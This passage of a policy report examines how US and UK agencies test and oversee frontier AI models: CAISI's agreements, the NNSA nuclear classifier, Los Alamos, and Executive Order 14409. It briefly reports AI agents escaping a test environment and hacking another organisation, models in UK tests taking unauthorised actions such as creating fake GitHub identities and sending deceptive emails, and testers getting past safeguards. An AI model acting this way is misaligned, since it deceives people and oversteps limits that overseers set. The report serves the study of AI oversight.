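NASA has since used the same approach for the landers that are to take astronauts to the Moon. In March 2026 the inspector general found that SpaceX's contract had grown by only 6 percent and Blue Origin's by less than 1 percent, according to Exterra JSC's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*. But SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* reports that the auditors also found gaps in crew safety. NASA was not making the uncrewed test flights enough like the real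 missions, and had not ensured that astronauts could fly SpaceX's lander by hand. As with the capsules, the contracts control costs well, but there are weaknesses in what NASA checks.

### Starliner's return

Since 2024, Boeing has added barriers and metal parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and software that fires them less often. In ground tests, the new arrangement lowered temperatures by about 100°F. Boeing has also changed the helium seal material and is redesigning the thruster valve. Its mission managers now work directly with NASA's, and in June the safety panel heard that the agency and the company had closed all 72 of the flight's observations and 22 of 28 anomalies. NASA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, according to Howell's *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026). One was to make the companies' simulator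 tests available to NASA, and another was to delay payments to Boeing until NASA has certified Starliner.

NASA announced on 28 September 2026 that the next Starliner flight would launch without a crew in December or January and that astronauts would fly in 2028, according to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026). Emily B gives January 2027 as the current launch date. The flight will test the heat protection, but Boeing will not finish the new valve until afterwards, so the 2028 crew will probably be the first to depend on the valve in space.

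NASA can put some pressure on Boeing because SpaceX can fill the gap. The agency cut Boeing's firm order from six flights to four in November 2025, and in May 2026 it began buying up to six more from SpaceX. In September, however, NASA said it planned to use its options for two further Starliner flights, because SpaceX intends to retire Crew Dragon, possibly by 2030. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) quotes Dana Weigel, a NASA manager, saying that Dragon "won't be around forever". That is a sensible reason to want a second spacecraft, but the investigators blamed the same wish for NASA's willingness to accept a faulty one. The wish will be stronger in 2028, when NASA has to decide whether Starliner's thrusters are ready for a crew.

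## The Commerce Department's testing agreements with AI developers

The Commerce Department has no leverage over frontier AI developers like NASA's over its spacecraft companies, which NASA paid and whose spacecraft it could refuse to put astronauts on. The department's testers work in a small office at NIST. The Biden administration set up the office as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026.

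Hundreds of organisations have joined the office's consortium under a public cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). A handful of leading developers have also signed memoranda of understanding with the office on testing their models, but the government keeps those memoranda secret.

### The consortium's CRADA

NIST wrote the consortium's standard agreement in December 2023. Two months later, NIST (2024) listed the first members, including Anthropic, Amazon and Apple as well as banks, universities and small non-profit groups. The members were to help NIST develop tests and guidelines for AI.

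The agreement is more open than the CRADA statute requires. Members exchange their results and can publish them after a 30-day review, during which other members can check the draft for their own secrets. The statute would have let NIST withhold joint results from the public for up to five years.

The AI consortium's inventions also go to the public. Its members gave up the kind of exclusive licences that had drawn Intel and its partners into the lithography agreement. NIST could hardly have divided exclusive fields of use among hundreds of organisations, many of them rivals, and a method for testing AI is more useful when everybody uses it.

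This openness limited what the government would see. Members share proprietary information only as far as the work needs it, which is sensible when a competitor may be in the same meeting, so NIST would learn little about how any one company built its models. The agreement also excluded testing specific models for national security purposes, though members could work on general methods for measuring whether AI helps people make weapons.

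Any member can leave on 30 days' notice and loses little by leaving, because membership carries no exclusive rights. NIST therefore had even less influence over members than the NIH had over the companies that voluntarily followed its genetic engineering rules, because those companies wanted the NIH to approve their production plans.

### What the 2025 revision removed

In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of that story, quotes the changes. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, along with work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin. It added a passage asking members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

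The story quotes the new wording directly, so there is little reason to doubt the change, but its significance is easy to overstate. The deleted words described what members might contribute rather than how they share results or protect secrets. NIST's testers also kept looking for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards that year.

NIST confirmed the change of emphasis in May 2026 by dropping "Safety" from the consortium's name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. More than 280 organisations belonged by then, and they had to sign an amendment to stay. NIST now wants the consortium to focus on measurement, standards, innovation, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption". NIST says it is also restarting the original consortium's group on chemical and biological security, so some of the safety work continues.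 The new terms allow national security research in separate groups, under requirements NIST will set later, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

### The secret memoranda

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to evaluate and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

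Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* reports that NIST refused to publish the memoranda, with a spokesperson citing "commercial sensitivities". That is a good reason to protect a company's technical secrets, but a weaker one for withholding basic terms such as how long testers get, whether the company must answer their questions and who decides what to publish. The consortium's CRADA shows that NIST can publish an agreement with AI companies without giving away anything valuable. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company that held back a model would be breaking a promise.

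The companies had their own reasons to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was important for testing to happen "at a national level". OpenAI was opposing a California bill at the time that would have imposed safety duties on developers, and Altman probably preferred a voluntary federal arrangement to a binding state law. Companies had supported the NIH's voluntary scheme for genetic engineering partly for the same reason.

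The public list of signatories was incomplete. In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to the Biden administration, mentioned in a podcast interview that Elon Musk's company xAI also had a memorandum. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that xAI and the government had signed it under Biden and never announced it.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Outsiders cannot compare the old terms with the new ones. Meta, another large developer, was not among the five companies.

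A few days later CAISI deleted the announcement from its website. According to sources in Gold's August CNN story, *'It feels like early COVID'*, the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order that Trump was about to sign. CAISI was also told to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. Much of what the public knows about the May agreements now comes from news reports.

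| | Consortium CRADA | Memoranda with developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who has signed | More than 280 organisations | Five developers, by May 2026 |
| Text | Public | Secret |
| Results | Members exchange them and publish after a 30-day review | The government has published few |
| National security tests of specific models | Excluded in 2023; under the 2026 terms, possible in separate groups | The main purpose |
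| Leaving | 30 days' notice | Terms not public |

### What the testers get to see

CAISI receives some models before the public does. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that companies had still not released, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic said that the American and British institutes both tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in February 2025. But it was unclear whether xAI, which had already signed its memorandum, let the American institute test Grok 3 before releasing it that month.

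Developers also give CAISI model versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to its May 2026 announcement. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters to catch what gets through. A tester who gets only refusals learns something about the safeguards but little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. A version without safeguards lets the tester measure that directly. The public cannot get such a version of a closed model, so this is probably the most valuable access CAISI has.

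The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can ask questions that they could not send to a company's ordinary servers. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that the government is best placed to measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the office the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably direct the classified ones.

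The best evidence about safeguard design comes from statements that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. Anthropic gave the American and British institutes several prototypes of its filters, models with and without the filters, internal documents about how the filters worked, and the scores the filters assigned during tests. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, so that testers could learn how its parts worked together.

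OpenAI gave the British institute a different kind of access for its work on biological weapons risks, letting testers switch off some safeguards, read internal policies, and see the hidden reasoning of the program that monitored conversations for danger. Hidden reasoning is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, which companies usually do not show in full. Neither government has publicly described having routine access to the hidden reasoning of the main models it tests.

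Neither government has publicly described receiving the weights of a closed American model. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it, change it and study how it works inside. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai publish theirs, so CAISI can examine these models more freely than those of American companies that have signed agreements with it.

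| Access | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Models before release | Yes | Yes |
| Versions without safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Classified testing | The agreements allow it | No public details |
| Safeguard design | Anthropic's filters; some of the design of ChatGPT Agent | Anthropic's filters; OpenAI's biological safeguards |
| Hidden reasoning | No public record | Reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor |
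| Weights of closed models | No public record | No public record |

The companies' public commitments centre on models they have released or are about to release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked another organisation. Government testing just before a public release would probably come too late to prevent such an accident, because the company would already be running the model internally.

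### What became public

The public has seen only a handful of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations. The American and British institutes published two joint reports on unreleased American models in late 2024, covering an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The testers got past most of Claude's built-in safeguards with methods that were already public. On a set of 40 cybersecurity exercises, o1 solved 45 percent, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model they tried.

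CAISI's later reports mostly concerned Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The findings are useful, but CAISI did not need an agreement to obtain them. The government also had an obvious interest in publishing results that made American models look good, so the reports are a poor guide to how it would treat an embarrassing result about an American partner.

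In June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing and sharing its results inside the government.

The pause does not seem to have been total, since CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released on 16 June. The office may have had an exemption for Chinese models, or the pause may have been lifted for a time. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. The story contrasts this with car safety, where the government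 crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results.

One of CAISI's partnerships has since produced a public benchmark. In February 2025 the institute signed a separate CRADA with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the result, DualChem, which Scale released on 28 October. It has 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that could be used for good or harm. CAISI chose the subject and helped Scale write the test.

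Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. The researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

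This safety finding about many companies' models was published under a CRADA after CAISI had stopped publishing its own reports on American models. The tests required no confidential information from the developers, so Scale needed no one's permission to publish. Publishing findings about developers' confidential models would be harder.

### The fixes of September 2025

The clearest evidence that testing changed company practice came in September 2025, when NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of work by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Both companies gave the details in their own statements.

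CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Under some conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI's engineers had noticed the flaws but thought other protections made them harmless. CAISI showed that an attack could succeed about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

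This is unusually good evidence that a government partner made a difference, because OpenAI's own engineers had looked at the problem and dismissed it. An outside researcher or a real attack might eventually have alerted the company to it, but OpenAI had no plan to fix it. Few earlier partnerships left such a clear record of what the company would have done alone.

The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its filters further. The two institutes found several ways past Anthropic's filters meant to stop people from getting help with dangerous weapons. Anthropic fixed individual weaknesses, and in one case redesigned part of the system because a single fix would have left similar weaknesses in place.

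It is harder to say what would have happened at Anthropic without the institutes, because the company also paid outside researchers to attack the same filters, and they might have found some of the weaknesses. Both companies also chose what to describe, and neither had much reason to publish a recommendation it had rejected. The fixes still show that government testers can find real problems when a company gives them enough access, and that a company will often fix them quickly when doing so does not delay a product.

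All these changes made safeguards stronger or closed security holes. The companies did not credit the institutes with persuading them to cancel a release, change how they trained a model or adopt a new rule about what was too dangerous to build. Such changes would be a far greater burden on the companies, and nothing in the public record shows that the testers asked for them.

### The British institute's access

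The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also has no power to stop a release. It tests many of the same models as CAISI, and the two have a memorandum on sharing research and testing. The British institute's findings seem to have reached developers more often, or at least more visibly. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

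That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which officials had told to stop publishing and which may have passed its findings to the companies in confidence. The British institute's advantage in money and staff is probably a better explanation than any difference in the agreements. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The institute also has closer links with the rest of its government. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's main authority on defending computer networks.

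The British government has published memoranda it signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, so it has been more open than the United States about the existence and purpose of its agreements. The memoranda are voluntary and cover much more than testing, including the use of AI in public services and the growth of the British economy. They promise cooperation with the institute on safety and security research, but they do not specify how many days testers get with a model, what testers may inspect or what a company must hand over. The detailed evidence of British access comes from the companies' own statements and the institute's published reports.

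### Staff, money and the power to object

CAISI has about 30 staff. Congress gave it $10 million for the year, and it can also borrow $10 million from a federal technology fund over two years, which brings the annual total to about $15 million. Estimates of its budget differ because some include the loan. The Associated Press left it out and put CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer included it and put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. Both comparisons imply that the British institute has about $80 million to $90 million a year.

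A team of thirty can do valuable work, as the ChatGPT Agent case shows, and CAISI's staff have included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI. But 40 evaluations in about two years is a heavy load for thirty people, especially when several companies release models at the same time and each may want an answer within weeks.

The office has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

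No law obliges a developer to submit a model to CAISI, wait for its results or follow its advice. If the testers think a model is too dangerous to release, they can tell the company and other officials, who may have powers of their own, but since June they have apparently been unable to warn the public.

The government did stop a release in 2026, but CAISI had little to do with it. Anthropic said in April that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June it released Fable, a public version with extra safeguards. The Commerce Department then imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw both models, because officials feared users could get round the safeguards. According to Mitchell in *SCOOP*, Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were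 "extraordinarily strong". The department lifted the controls after about two weeks.

Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, and that Fall received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. According to Transformer, however, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between the president's advisers and business leaders. If Anthropic's account of the tests is right, the Commerce Department blocked a model whose safeguards its own specialists rated highly. CAISI could just as easily object to a model and fail to interest anyone with the power to block it.

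Cooperation is still legally voluntary, but this episode showed developers that the department that runs CAISI can take their products off the market. That threat probably makes companies more willing to let CAISI test their models. It may also make them more careful about what they reveal, since word of any weakness they admit could reach officials who want to impose controls.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politics shape the findings, while others thought it might bring CAISI more attention and money. CAISI's official duties already conflict, because it tests American models for danger and also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.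 The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted nuclear power and judged its safety, but unlike CAISI it could refuse a licence.

The June executive order created a separate programme of voluntary reviews. Its testing framework was still secret on 10 September, a month after officials finished it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

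Two proposals in Congress would strengthen CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing duties into law, raise its annual funding to $20 million and order a study of whether it needs more powers or should move out of NIST. A draft of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would also require CAISI to license private auditors and frontier developers to hire one, though developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. As Transformer describes them, neither proposal would let CAISI block a release.

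## National laboratories and security agencies with access to frontier models

CAISI has never publicly described receiving the weights of a closed American model, but a nuclear weapons laboratory has had the weights of one since May 2025. The Department of Energy's laboratories, the military and the intelligence agencies have their own partnerships with AI developers. They can offer companies classified knowledge, powerful computers and large contracts, which CAISI cannot. They also want the models for their own work, and an agency can use a model every day without learning much about how it works.

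### Model weights at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI's representatives arrived that May with armed guards, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases.

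The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, where scientists from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share it. They study topics including how plutonium ages and how to guard against biological threats, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test in 1992, so the laboratories rely on simulations and on data from more than a thousand earlier tests to judge whether old weapons still work. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

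Los Alamos clearly has the right to use o3. The model runs on the laboratory's own machine, which is not connected to the internet, so scientists can give it secret data that they could not send to OpenAI's servers. Because the laboratory holds the weights, it could technically also record the model's internal activations, retrain it or remove its safeguards. But a contract can forbid all of this, and the announcements by OpenAI and the laboratory describe only scientific work with the model. According to Vox, staff type questions at their desks much as other customers do.

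OpenAI presumably sent armed guards because it feared theft, but it was still willing to give a copy of o3's weights to a laboratory with decades of practice in guarding secrets. The risk of theft therefore does not always prevent a company from sharing weights with a government. However, a copy goes out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026, and a laboratory that held only o3 would learn little from it about the newer model.

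The safety research OpenAI and Los Alamos have described concerns how people use models. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) reports a year of joint work on how bioscience researchers can use AI safely. According to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025), the partners developed tests that go beyond written questions and come closer to real laboratory conditions. The company has also learned from an event where more than 1,000 government scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave feedback on the answers.

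In the lithography partnership of the 1990s, the laboratories understood the technology because their own scientists had developed much of it, whereas AI companies bring them a finished product. "We find ourselves not in a leadership role here," Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, has had a more direct effect on a developer's safeguards. In April 2024 it began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the model ran in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. A company can't easily do this testing alone, because its staff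 can't recognize secrets in the model's answers that they aren't allowed to know.

After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The NNSA could not share classified material, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations.

They got round this by using artificial conversations. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish work on weapons from ordinary questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and classified the list at a level that let Anthropic's team see it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, then used example prompts from the agency to generate test cases, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

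Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier had caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas most real conversations about nuclear subjects are presumably innocent. In a test of about 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would still have a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80. The perfect score on harmless prompts is therefore weak evidence of how often the classifier would flag ordinary users.

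Real conversations were harder to classify. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these errors with another tool, which has more context because it reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who were trying deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was on.

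Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) highlighted the 5.2 percent of harmful prompts that the classifier missed. A determined user could keep rewording a question until it got through, although repeated attempts also increase the chance of being caught. Anthropic initially ran the classifier on only part of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards.

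Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reason to present the project favorably. The project is still one of the clearest cases of a government agency improving a company's safety practice, because Anthropic could hardly have written a reliable list of warning signs without people with classified knowledge. The company also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA if they chose to.

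The National Nuclear Security Administration learned how Claude answered dangerous questions and how the classifier scored the test prompts. It did not need Claude's weights or training records to learn either, and Anthropic does not mention sharing them in its account.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump began a much larger partnership in November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Trump, 2025). It directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' computers, scientific data and instruments with AI models to speed up research.

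The order lists CRADAs first among the ways to work with outside partners. It told the Energy Secretary to write standard agreements, including some for sharing data and models, and to set policies on patents and trade secrets. It also required strict vetting and cybersecurity rules for outsiders who use the department's data and computers. These rules protect the government's secrets from its partners. The order gave the laboratories no matching right to inspect a partner's model, though a model-sharing agreement could include one. The Secretary must report every year on subjects such as scientific advances, partnerships and commercial results, but the required subjects do not include safety.

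In December, 24 organisations signed collaboration agreements with the Department of Energy. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among them. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that covers information sharing and leaves individual projects to later agreements.

Some partners will also receive federal money. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced the first projects it had chosen, along with more than $800 million in commitments from partners. A CRADA cannot send federal money to a company, so the department's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) are based on its power to make research agreements that are neither purchases nor grants. The laboratories' work can come under a "Bridge Agreement (using CRADA authority)", a term in Fermilab's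 *FFDG Prime Contract*.

Funding gives the department leverage that a laboratory lacks in an ordinary CRADA. It pays for a milestone only after accepting the work, decides after six months whether a project should continue, and can end the agreement if the company misses a deadline. The security section, which deals with foreign influence, requires companies to disclose the foreign connections of key staff and does not let them appeal the department's decision about a security risk.

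The public will learn more from some awards than from others, because each has either "open" or "proprietary" data terms. The laboratories' freedom to study a company's model will probably depend on the project agreement the company negotiates with them. That freedom could matter a good deal, since the template lists developing "self-improving AI models" among the programme's purposes.

### Executive Order 14409

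Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the security agencies a formal role in judging models (Federal Register, 2026). The order deals almost entirely with the danger of AI hacking, which had recently led Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model from the public.

Officials had 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the test measures only hacking, a model that was dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not qualify.

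Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building would qualify. If so, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These might be companies that run power grids or banks and want to find their security weaknesses before hackers do. This limited release could come well before the public one.

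The order makes this access subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property terms, and to precautions against insider misuse, but leaves officials to work out the details. It does not mention weights, hidden reasoning or training records. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that participating companies might face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". The companies would have no duty to answer these questions.

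One clause of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used such a power when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models later that month.

The NSA can assess a model even if its developer refuses to submit it, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out on the day of the signing. The director also decides when to share assessments with developers, according to a letter from a Republican senator, *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). A company could learn that officials considered its model dangerous without learning why.

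The order also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Its members would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Unlike the government's automated exchange of threat indicators, the clearinghouse is supposed to follow a report through to a fix, as the joint safety team in aviation does.

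But the clearinghouse is voluntary too, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned companies that a court might order them to hand over data about flaws they had shared. The firm also advised them to check that their contributions fell within the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

### The framework that officials did not publish

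On 4 August 2026 the White House showed companies the voluntary framework the order had called for. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with some smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also attended and that the companies agreed to the arrangement. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

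The administration said it did not plan to publish the text, so the only public accounts of its contents come from people who saw it or heard about it.

| | The order, June 2026 | The framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk |
| Who judges | The NSA director decides which models qualify | Officials from several parts of the administration run the review |
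| What developers submit | Access to a covered model | A version as close as possible to the one they will launch |
| How long | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Security | Terms to be agreed | A high-security environment with detailed records of access |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Apparently left out |

Nolan's source said the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". These terms determine which companies the government expects to see, and they could be broader than the order's test of hacking ability.

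Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more relevant to what the public will use. But officials then see the model late, when changing it is expensive and the company may already have been using it internally for months.

Nolan also pointed to Axios' report that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a significant step because few governments have tried to control how companies use their models internally. But the order asks for precautions against insiders, so the line may mean only that few government employees could access the model. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right without the text.

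Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reported that open-weight models are excluded. This leaves out models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developers that worry Washington most. The NSA can still download these models once they are public, which limits the loss, but it cannot test them before release, and nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards.

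American officials have also reportedly asked developers to let US agencies test new models before the UK AI Security Institute does. If developers agree, the British testers could have less time before a release, and the public might learn less, because the British institute publishes findings that an agency working in secret might not. Nolan reports that the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had connected the models to the internet and switched off some of their safeguards, so it was partly disclosing a failure of its own precautions.

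### The NSA and the Pentagon as customers

The NSA decides which models are dangerous, and it also wants to use them. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said at a conference in late August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Kosiba did not name the companies involved or say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model.

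Defense One pointed out that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving a model for security testing. Only the last is clearly about safety, and even that can mean using the model to test a network's defences. A presidential memorandum of 5 June put more weight on use, telling security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to avoid depending on one supplier.

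The New York Times reported that the NSA was trying out a version of Mythos. According to Defense One's summary, the agency was using it to test the defences of American military networks and to evaluate how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA probably learns more about a model's hacking skills from this work than it would from a short test. But the work also gives the agency a reason to keep those skills secret, and perhaps to want them to grow. NASA faced a related conflict when it had to judge the safety of a Boeing capsule it needed.

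The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in 2026 by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was unresolved in late August, though the NSA had obtained exceptions that let it keep working with the company.

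The Pentagon had other suppliers. On 31 August it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for sensitive but unclassified work, which had started with Google's Gemini. More than 1.7 million people had used the platform by then, according to Gil (2026), in *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for ‘Warfighters’*. Using a chatbot does not give them any right to see how it works.

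Most of the earlier partnerships raised the question of whether the government could make a company more careful, but here the government was pressing a company to loosen its restrictions. It is reasonable to argue that elected officials and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide what the military may do. But a designation meant for security threats is a heavy penalty for a disagreement over contract terms, and other developers will have noticed it.

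### Secrecy, and whether review has become licensing

The case for secrecy is strongest for the hacking test itself. If officials published the questions, developers could train models to answer them, or to score just below the threshold. Hostile hackers would learn which skills the NSA thinks most useful. Companies might also show officials less of an unreleased model if they expected rivals to read about it. The Congressional Research Service warned that a store of sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. That risk is a reason to guard the information closely and to collect no more than the testers need.

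These reasons apply much less to the rules. Officials could say who runs the review, what testers may inspect and how a company can contest a designation without revealing any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight under a civilian agency, where Congress and the public could question it more easily.

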